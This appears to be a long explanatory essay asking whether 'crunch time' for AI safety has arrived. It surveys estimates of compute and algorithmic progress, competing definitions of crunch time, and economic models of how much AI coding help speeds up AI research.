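# Is It Already Crunch Time for AI Safety? Faster AI Research and What It Would Mean for Safety Work

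## Background: where AI progress comes from

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that the people who build and run them never intended. Some forecasters argue that "crunch time" for this work has already begun. They mean roughly the last period in which safety work can change the outcome before the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They argue this because AI systems have become useful in the research that produces better AI systems, so each generation may arrive sooner than the one before. Judging this argument requires knowing what AI progress consists of, how fast it has been, and what the people who produce it do.

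### Computing power and better methods

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, begins as a very large network of adjustable numbers. Training on huge amounts of text and practice problems adjusts these numbers until the network gives good answers. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication. More arithmetic in training has generally produced a more capable model, so the first source of progress is computing power, or "compute".

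The compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold total.

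The second source is better methods. A developer who filters the training text more carefully, or adopts a better network design, can reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The term is slightly misleading because the measured fall includes gains from better data as well as from better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts data as a third driver, but most estimates of algorithmic progress cannot separate its effects from those of better algorithms.

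Effective compute puts both sources on one scale:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain from better methods

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates software progress with the example that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The gains from physical compute and better algorithms multiply together. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, took its growth rates from Epoch AI: 4 to 5 times a year for physical compute and about 3 times a year for algorithms. At the low end of that range, a developer that kept up with both trends would train next year's model as if it had twelve times this year's compute and the same algorithms. This twelvefold increase is slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor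 of ten). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gets a similar result by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10.

### How fast the methods improve

Anyone can check the compute figure, at least roughly, against chip sales and power bills. The algorithmic figure is much softer.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted the words in a standard body of text. The paper found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a little under a threefold improvement a year. The study covers only pre-training, the first and longest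 stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out much of the recent improvement, which has come from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), published at the end of 2025, gives a far higher estimate. Scher combined scores from ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate across thresholds was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average, with weights set by judgment, was about 60-fold.

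These figures measure how fast followers catch up, so they do not refute the estimate of 3. Once one company has shown that a capability is possible, others can reach it with less compute, partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a company at the frontier much less, because it has no better model to copy. A forecaster of frontier progress wants to know how much further better methods will stretch the leading developer's own compute next year. Measuring that directly would require training a giant model with outdated methods, which nobody has a reason to pay for.

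Scher's method is also fragile. Different thresholds gave rates from 2 to 30,000 times a year. In one case the line began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. A week of research did not produce that gap. A critic blamed the result on two such models, but when Scher reran the numbers without them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the point and agreed that 3 was too low for catching up. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

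Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho put the rate at around 10 times a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho acknowledged that the evidence for this figure is thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few scores span a long period. The 2024 study also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. One critic estimated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower because of this assumption.

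More fundamentally, part of the measured gain may not come from new ideas. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Ho offers two explanations. One is better data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars. The other is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If that trend continued to the scale of frontier models, the Transformer would need thousands of times less compute. A company that only bought more chips would then record rapid "algorithmic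 progress" from an idea published years earlier. However, the experiments were tiny, and the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew close to 5,000-fold in its sample, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. The compute needed for a given capability varied much more between individual developers, by up to 61-fold.

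The newest pooled estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (late October 2026), brings the rate back down to about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four earlier results. The main one is the fall in the compute needed to *run* a model at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, about 3.2 times a year. Tadepalli chose it because that compute determines how many AI workers a company can put on its own research. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The pool includes none of the catch-up estimates.

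So threefold a year remains a defensible estimate of how fast methods improve at the frontier, though it is probably low if post-training counts, and it is too uncertain to quote to a decimal place. The uncertainty matters because AI systems that help with research can improve methods long before they can add much hardware. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, methods supply about 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If methods improve tenfold a year, their share is 62%, and faster research would raise total growth considerably more than in the threefold case.

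### What AI researchers do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) defines AI research as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It describes a rough division of labor at the leading companies between research scientists and research engineers, though the two jobs overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time, while research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks.

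Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) labels these phases decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a team suspects that a new way of filtering web text would improve training. Someone first has to *decide* to commit people and chips to the idea. The team then *designs* a fair comparison, with and without the filter, and *builds* the code and the two datasets. It *runs* the training, watching for crashes, restarting failed machines and keeping a large cluster of chips busy. It *analyzes* the results, especially whether a gain in a small model is likely to survive in a large one. Finally, it *communicates* the finding to the people who choose what goes into the next main model, and the cycle starts again with their decision.

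The taxonomy also includes a scale for how far AI has taken over each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI's staff based the first ratings on their own judgment. The list describes how people do research now, and AI systems working mostly with one another might not need some of the tasks, such as writing summary memos.

The phases in the list depend on one another, so writing code ten times faster does not make research ten times faster. OpenAI observes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, and that as AI takes over some tasks, the ones that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is a further limit, since an experiment that takes a minute to write may still need a week on thousands of chips.

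### From Good's argument to a gradual version

The idea that machines might improve themselves dates back to at least 1965, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it.

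Good's argument shows that an ultraintelligent machine could lead to better machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the search for the next by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find. The argument also doesn't cover the years before an ultraintelligent machine exists.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that popular accounts of the intelligence explosion have two phases. In the first, humans do all the research and progress is fairly predictable. In the second, somebody builds a superintelligence, which takes over the research and makes years of progress in days or weeks. Cotra thought this was too all-or-nothing. GPT-4, then the leading model, could not do AI research alone, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs, and several researchers Cotra knew already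 gave it simple tasks. One of them put off coding tasks for six hours while ChatGPT was down.

In Cotra's picture, the feedback starts when researchers hand a small part of their work to current models, which makes the next generation slightly easier to build. That generation can do harder and more varied tasks, so researchers hand over more, and the generation after it becomes easier still to build. If nothing fundamental blocks the cycle, AI systems end up doing all of the research. The result looks much like Good's scenario, except that progress has been speeding up for some time before any superintelligence exists. A forecaster who has assumed that only humans do the research should therefore expect the milestones sooner than they had. Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before full automation and how much after.

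Three years later, specialists still disagree about whether the cycle has begun in earnest. Toner and colleagues held a workshop in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They report that some observers see today's use of AI in research as the early stage of Good's loop, while others consider it about as significant as the move from paper to spreadsheets. The two camps have different assumptions about how research works, so new data may not change either camp's mind.

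The questions for AI safety are whether AI research is about to get much faster because AI systems are doing more of it and, if so, what safety researchers should do differently now.

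## What people mean by crunch time

Whether crunch time has begun depends heavily on what the term means. Writers on AI risk have used it for periods as short as the gap between training a model and deploying it, and as long as a century. The century-long sense came first, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, described the present as crunch time for the whole human species and compared it to "the hour before the final exam".

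In 2021 Eli Tyre kept "crunch time" as a name for this century and added "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years before the deadline. Tyre was responding to a claim then common among people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They said that most of the useful work would happen at the very end, because only then would it be clear what needed doing. Until then researchers have to reason in the abstract, but near the end they can experiment on systems that are built along the same lines as the dangerous ones and are capable enough to fail in realistic ways. If that is right, Tyre argued, the job in 2021 was to prepare by learning the relevant fields, getting access to the leading developers, and finding out how much rest makes a researcher most productive. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*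 is more critical of the claim, and suggests that people who call present work marginal are mostly short of ideas, though it grants that their reasoning has some logic.

Readers soon dropped the word "final". Tyre regretted the choice of term and considered changing it to "endgame", but by then people were already confusing the two meanings.

### Definitions that start with a capability

In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman (2023) places crunch time shortly before developers deploy "critical" models, roughly the first ones dangerous enough for a mistake to be catastrophic, but doesn't say how long it lasts. By then, Stein-Perlman writes, there would probably be stronger models to help with safety research, a clearer picture of the systems that need to be made safe, governments trying to act, and a more crowded field, though many of these differences depend on whether the people involved realize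 that they are near the end.

Some researchers who run safety experiments on current models use a narrower term, "early crunch time". It begins when a company finishes training the first model that could cause a catastrophe if the company were careless with it, and ends when the company starts using that model internally. On this view, about 90% of the real safety work happens in that period, and each day of delay may cost a billion dollars in revenue. Earlier experiments use weak stand-ins for the dangerous model and are useful mainly because they save days or hours later.

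The main text of the 2025 revision of Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model defines crunch time as the period from when AI could do 20% of AI research tasks to when it could do 100%. The range comes from Davidson, whose main measure of takeoff speed in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. AI can "readily" automate a task if it would be profitable for organizations to make the changes needed to use AI for it, and if they could make those changes within a year by treating them as a priority. When AI reaches the 20% threshold, companies may therefore have automated a much smaller share of tasks.

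The summary of the same revision instead defines the period as running from society's "wake-up" to full automation of the economy. Wake-up is when many powerful actors see that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year and start investing accordingly. In the model, this happens when AI could do 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research tasks, so the two versions of crunch time begin together. In reality they might not, since investors could invest heavily long before AI can do a fifth of the research, or AI could pass that threshold while most of society pays no attention. The two versions also end at different times, because AI research needs no robots and, in the model, is automated a year or two before the rest of the economy.

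Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described a later period in an interview recorded in 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. This period begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company, and perhaps at all AI companies, and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. Cotra expects it to last about 12 months without a deliberate slowdown, but also mentions 6 or 18 months. Cotra thinks the period matters because AI systems would by then be good enough to do much of the safety work.

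In the main text of the Takeoff Speeds revision, crunch time ends when AI systems take over the last of the research. The crunch time Cotra describes on the podcast starts at roughly that point.

### Definitions that start with a forecast or a decision

A rule proposed in 2022 counts any period as crunch time if there is at least a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years, regardless of what AI can already do. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Many people plan around the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The argument for the rule is that if being unprepared could be fatal, they should plan around the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, as they would if astronomers saw a 10% chance of an alien landing within 10 or 15 years.

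Critics questioned whether experts agreed on such a forecast. One estimate gave AGI a chance of more than 10% within 14 years, and a 2019 survey of researchers implied about 8% by 2032. The proposer replied that even 6% or 7% within ten years would call for the same actions. The threshold was therefore a level of risk at which the proposer thought people should get to work, not a boundary between two states of the world. The rule also permits a very long crunch time. If the chance of AGI stayed at 10% in every decade, it would take about 66 years for the odds of its arrival to reach one half, and all of those years would count as crunch time.

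Rose Hadshar proposed in 2023 to stop assuming that there is a single period to find. Hadshar starts with all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. Some matter more than others, and some are easier to influence. Past decisions are beyond influence, and how easy a future one is to influence depends on who is trying: a government adviser and an engineer at an AI company can reach different people. Hadshar writes no formula, but the picture amounts to one:

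leverage of a period = sum, over its decisions, of importance × ease of influence

Crunch time is then a period in which leverage is unusually concentrated. There may be no such period. Leverage could be spread over several separate periods, fall gradually as people lose control over events, or already be mostly in the past. The pattern could also differ between Washington and the AI companies, so that one group has a crunch time and the other does not. This is the most careful of the definitions and the hardest to apply. Hadshar knew of no work on concrete signs that such a period is beginning.

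Hadshar also mentions, with approval, a more practical definition, which is that it is crunch time when aiming for direct effects matters relatively more than putting oneself in a better position for later. A student who leaves a degree to work on an urgent safety problem is acting as if it were crunch time in this sense, regardless of what percentage of AI research AI can do.

The definitions compare as follows. Where their proponents named no sign, the last column gives the nearest observable one.

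| Definition | Begins | Ends | What would show that it had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre, 2021 ("final") | A few months to a few years before the deadline | The deadline: AI that must already be safe | Researchers can experiment on close relatives of the dangerous systems |
| The 10% rule, 2022 | AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years | AGI arrives, or the chance falls | Well-supported forecasts of 10% or more |
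| Hadshar, 2023 | Important decisions that people can influence become unusually concentrated | They thin out, or slip beyond anyone's influence | No agreed sign |
| Stein-Perlman, 2023 | Shortly before deployment of critical models | Deployment | A developer prepares to release a model able to cause a catastrophe |
| "Early crunch time" | The first such model finishes training | The company starts using it internally | The company's own tests place the model above its danger threshold |
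| Takeoff Speeds revision, 2025, main text | AI could do 20% of AI research tasks | AI could do 100% | Companies could profitably hand over a fifth of the work within a year |
| Takeoff Speeds revision, 2025, summary | Society's wake-up | Full automation of the economy | Investment in AI heads for trillions of dollars a year |
| Cotra, 2025 | AI research is almost fully automated | AI becomes too powerful to control | AI writes and reviews nearly all code changes, and discoveries come faster |
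| By action | Direct work beats building capacity for later | Building capacity is better again, or nothing helps | No single fact: the answer depends on the person |

### Earlier declarations

People have been asking for at least five years whether crunch time has arrived. In 2021 someone asked on an online forum whether it was crunch time yet and whether people who might help should change their plans. Much of the response was career advice. A safety researcher answered no, and said newcomers should follow a normal path, such as joining the best PhD program that would take them, because much better help in five or ten years was worth more than poor help now. The researcher guessed that fewer than half of colleagues would say it was crunch time or close to it. Another commenter suggested looking at what organizations concerned with AI risk were doing, and noted that they were still hiring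 people to work on plenty of other problems.

Alex Lintz wrote in January 2025 that there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time". Lintz noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expected AGI within about three years. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could give better answers by using more computing power on each one, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched it cheaply. Lintz also noted that investment was rising fast, a new US administration had taken office, and companies seemed likely to keep more of their best models to themselves. Lintz concluded that people should give much less weight to plans that need several years. A critic replied that the events of the previous year were evidence against many of these claims, since freely available models had moved closer to the frontier and safety researchers outside the companies were mostly better placed to do research than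 those inside. The reply weakens part of Lintz's advice, particularly the suggestion to get a job at a leading company, more than the forecast of short timelines.

The declarations of 2026 are blunter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI systems will take over all of AI research in the present period. Clark does not use the term "crunch time", but he is describing the approach to Cotra's window and the later part of the period in the Takeoff Speeds revision. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Into the endgame* (2026), named the summer of 2026 as the decisive moment and thought that the next generation of AI would probably bring a loss of control or a large-scale catastrophe. *Have we already lost?* (2026) considers whether the AI safety community has passed the point after which disaster is both likely and beyond its influence, which would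 mean that crunch time had already ended. It concludes that the community has not passed that point.

The podcast Cognitive Revolution reissued Cotra's interview as *It's Crunch Time*. In the interview, Cotra treats crunch time as still to come and asks whether a funder would be ready if it began in six years. The new title may well reflect a different definition, or just have been chosen because it is catchy.

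### Hard cases

Suppose that one company automates its research and tells nobody. Cotra thinks this could happen if the company were so far ahead of its rivals that it could do without the income from selling its best model, but bets that competition will keep companies fairly open at first. In this scenario, crunch time has begun by Cotra's definition but not by the wake-up definition, because society has not yet woken up to what is happening. The 10% rule gives different results for insiders and outsiders because they have different evidence and therefore make different forecasts. Under that rule, the company's safety staff should drop their long projects at once, while a university researcher has no reason to. Rumors would help a little, but Cotra doubts that talk at San Francisco parties can justify costly action by governments in Washington, London or Brussels. Hadshar goes further,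 saying that a concentrated period of important decisions makes little practical difference if nobody is confident that it is happening.

If the crunch lasts five years, someone who spends the first two in training still has three in which to use it, so building capacity can remain the better choice well into the period. Some of Tyre's preparations assume a short crunch. For example, Tyre considered paying someone to be always available to talk through research problems, which would be too expensive in ordinary life but worth it at the very end. Few people would keep that up for five years. The Takeoff Speeds revision, which expects crunch time to last several years, warns against desperate measures because a gamble that makes sense with three months left could do lasting damage with three years left. Cotra would like the world to take ten or twenty years to get through the window instead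 of one. That would make crunch time longer by Cotra's definition and weaken the reasons for treating it as a crunch.

People might recognize the period only afterwards. "Early crunch time" assumes that a company trains a dangerous model and then decides whether to use it. But a company might instead improve a system of many models and tools piece by piece, and nobody might notice that the whole system had become dangerous until long afterwards. Economists often date the start of a recession months later, and those dates are still useful, but nobody can use a late date to decide when to change jobs. This problem is worst for the definition by action, which is meant to guide choices, because people would see the right choice only in hindsight.

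In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, and some people in the San Francisco Bay Area concluded that AGI was close. The Takeoff Speeds revision compares them to the stock market, which Paul Samuelson joked had predicted nine of the last five recessions. By any definition based on what AI could do, they were wrong to think that crunch time had come. Under the 10% rule, though, anyone who had good grounds in 2016 for a 10% chance of AGI within ten years was right to declare crunch time, even though the ten years have passed without it. If such forecasts are well calibrated, AGI will fail to arrive in time in nine out of ten cases.

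### Two questions in one

People who ask "Are we in crunch time?" are usually asking both what is happening in the world and what to do. The first question might be whether AI can do a fifth of AI research, or whether one company has automated nearly all of it. Its answer is the same for everyone, even if few people know it. The answer to the second question also depends on a person's skills, position and alternatives.

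A simple calculation separates them. Let *p* be the probability that crunch time has begun, in some factual sense stated in advance. Let *G* be what a person gains by switching to direct work if it has begun, and *L* what the person loses by switching if it has not. Switching is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

An experienced researcher at an AI company can turn to an urgent problem tomorrow and go back to other work next year. The gain from switching might be three times the loss, in which case this person should switch at any probability above 25%. A first-year student who would have to leave a degree and couldn't yet contribute much might face a loss three times the gain, and should wait until the probability passes 75%. If both put the probability at 48%, where Hadshar imagines someone's estimate staying indefinitely, the researcher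 should switch and the student should wait, even though they agree about AI.

Much of the dispute over earlier declarations looks like this. The researcher who advised newcomers in 2021 to get a PhD was weighing a large *L* against a small *G*. Lintz thought that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could make that scenario a top priority, because people often lose little by preparing for early AGI if it comes late, so *L* is small. The two pieces of advice are compatible, and they don't establish how close AGI was.

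Organizations have to set such thresholds too, and they may find it harder. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, imagined running a large foundation as signs of an intelligence explosion appeared, and dithering for fear of spending $10 billion on a false start and having nothing left. Cotra found this entirely plausible, and pointed out that a grant at Open Philanthropy normally had to pass through several layers of approval. One response to Tyre's proposal in 2021 raised the same difficulty for the whole field. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as the signal and who may give it. Otherwise, people could spend much of the remaining time arguing about whether the signal has come.

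## What it would mean to double algorithmic progress

The case that crunch time has begun rests largely on a forecast that AI will soon double the pace of algorithmic progress. That pace is usually estimated at threefold a year. Doubling it would fit two years' gains into one, and because successive improvements multiply, the yearly gain would be ninefold.

Most claims about AI speeding up research concern something other than the rate of algorithmic progress. A company could truthfully report that its staff write code eight times as fast in a year when its models improve only a third faster than before. The table follows one example through four quantities that are easy to confuse. The first two steps come from a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The last two use a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety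 research group.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up | How many times faster a person writes working code with AI help | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | How many times more research output a person produces, counting all parts of the job | 2.8 |
| Research speed-up | How many times faster research progress becomes, with the supply of computing power held fixed | 1.8 |
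| Overall pace of AI progress | How fast effective compute grows, including growth from larger training runs | 1.3 to 1.5 times the old pace |

Doubling algorithmic progress means a research speed-up of 2.

Researcher uplift is the hardest of the four to define precisely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, defines it through a hypothetical trade. A company's uplift is 4 if it would be indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up to have all its staff do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring. Kwa uses the same definition. Having four times as many people would be worth much less than having the same people work four times as fast, because extra people cannot analyze an experiment before somebody has run it. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI tends to overstate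 uplift, because that work includes jobs nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into uplift.

### From code to research output

Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one might expect an uplift of about 1.8, because a job with eight hours of coding and eight hours of other work would take nine hours instead of sixteen. The uplift could not exceed 2 even if coding took no time.

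That calculation assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they had, their code output would also have risen only 1.8-fold, but it rose eightfold. They must have changed the mix, presumably because the extra code was worth having. For example, a researcher who can set up an experiment in minutes may try five ideas instead of spending a day choosing one.

A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, allows for this:

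research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and assumed that AI helped only with code. Producing 8 times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The formula includes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If producing code takes 1% less time relative to other work, a person who uses time well raises the ratio of code to other work by σ percent. At σ = 0, the two are like left and right shoes, in Kwa's comparison, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values, they are like butter and margarine. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies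 the same measure to computing power and research labor, calls inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

Nobody knows σ for code and other research work, so Kwa tried a range. With *g* for the coding speed-up, *M* for the rise in code output and *U* for researcher uplift, the general formulas are:

*U* = [β*g*<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

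*M* = *g*<sup>σ</sup> / *U*<sup>σ−1</sup>

Anthropic had published *M* but not *g*, so for each σ, Kwa calculated the coding speed-up that would have produced eight times the code, and the corresponding uplift.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
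| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have little use for more of it, so only an enormous coding speed-up could have led them to produce eight times as much. That speed-up also frees most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers shift their time into coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

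The near-perfect balance is partly luck. To a first approximation, σ has no effect when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output rose 20-fold, the uplift would change by roughly 40% for each unit of σ under the same approximation, and Kwa's method would be much less appealing.

The figure of 8 also rules out some values of σ. At σ = 0, code output could at most double, no matter how fast coding became. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending 3.5% of their time on code, which Kwa finds implausibly low. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, which would mean that other work does not strictly limit the value of code.

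The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. If that share was a third, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 2, and if it was 70%, the uplift would be 4.3. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and says a fuller analysis should vary it. AI help with other work would also raise the estimate, from 2.83 to 3.22 if it made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive.

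### What the line count leaves out

Counting lines treats all code as equal. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, and least with code that could ruin an expensive training run. Kwa built a second model in which the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on the rest. If coding time used to be split evenly between the two kinds, an eightfold rise in lines implies a speed-up of about 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and researcher uplift falls to 2.5. Across the splits Kwa considers plausible, uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7.

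Three other problems could bring the uplift below 2. The first is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same work. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added more lines when they could use AI. The ratio had a central value of 1.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57, based on only ten developers. Dividing by 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and the second model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the rise. Code per person had already reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it climbed to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones.

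People also write code that is barely worth having. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The models already include diminishing returns to code, so this matters only if people write even more low-value code than the models predict. The third problem, poor use of time, could lead them to do so. The formulas assume that researchers divide their hours to get the most research done, but in practice they may write more code because coding with AI is fun or their employer encourages it.

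Kwa still thinks that uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa changed his estimate too much because of one number, since early on "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and excluding very low-value code roughly halves what remains, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement with internal data on what its code does and how its researchers spend their time.

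### From researchers to progress

Faster researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. Greenblatt's rule for combining the two is another Cobb-Douglas formula:

research speed-up = researcher uplift<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

The second term is the factor by which the computing power available for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a company whose staff and experiments both became *X* times faster would do research *X* times faster. Holding computing power fixed isolates the effect of AI help and makes the second term equal 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then gives a research speed-up of 1.77. Doubling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Rush's numbers give a speed-up of only 1.3.

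The exponents are judgments, and Greenblatt considers both 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible" for the weight on researchers. If the weight is 0.7, an uplift of 2.7 doubles algorithmic progress, so Kwa's estimate of 2.83 would mean that the doubling has already happened. If the weight is 0.3, Kwa's estimate gives a speed-up of only 1.4, and a doubling needs an uplift of 10. Evidence about programmers is therefore not enough to show whether algorithmic progress has doubled. The answer also depends on how badly research suffers when people speed up and the chips don't, which specialists dispute. Greenblatt offers the rule only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

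Compute also grows. Kwa imagines a company whose compute increases eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. The rule then gives a factor of about 2 from the researchers and about 2.5 from the chips, or about 5.1 together. Kwa takes this to mean that research goes 5.1 times faster, but the rule ignores that improvements tend to get harder to find, which would offset part of the gain. A company that measured only the contribution of AI labor would record the doubling but not the gain from additional compute.

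The last step is to convert the research speed-up into a change in the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on larger training runs that AI help does little to speed up in the short run. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms, so a research speed-up of 1.77 raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.5. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms account for only 44% of progress, and the same speed-up raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.3.

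Doubling the *overall* pace is therefore much harder than doubling algorithmic progress. By Greenblatt's figures, it requires an uplift of about 5.3, or about 8.6 with the 44% share. As Greenblatt understands it, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8. Anthropic has estimated that the necessary uplift is roughly ten times what it observes, which would be about 40 based on the fourfold gain in its staff survey. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this, and thinks an uplift of 40 would speed up progress far more than twofold unless the survey was measuring something vaguer than uplift.

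At one point, Kwa's note treats an uplift of 3.5 as enough to meet Anthropic's danger threshold. But that uplift doubles only algorithmic progress, while the threshold is based on progress from all sources.

### Two years at double speed

With compute growing 4-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress overnight and compute kept growing as before, effective compute would grow 4 × 9 = 36-fold a year, or 1,296-fold in two years. That growth would have taken 2.9 years at the old pace, so the doubling would save about eleven months.

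An overnight doubling is the extreme case. If the algorithmic rate instead climbs steadily and reaches double at the end of the two years, it averages one and a half times the old rate. The two years then bring three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old rate, a factor of 27. Compute contributes another factor of 16, for a combined gain of 432. That would have taken about 2.4 years at the old pace, so the speedup saves a little over five months.

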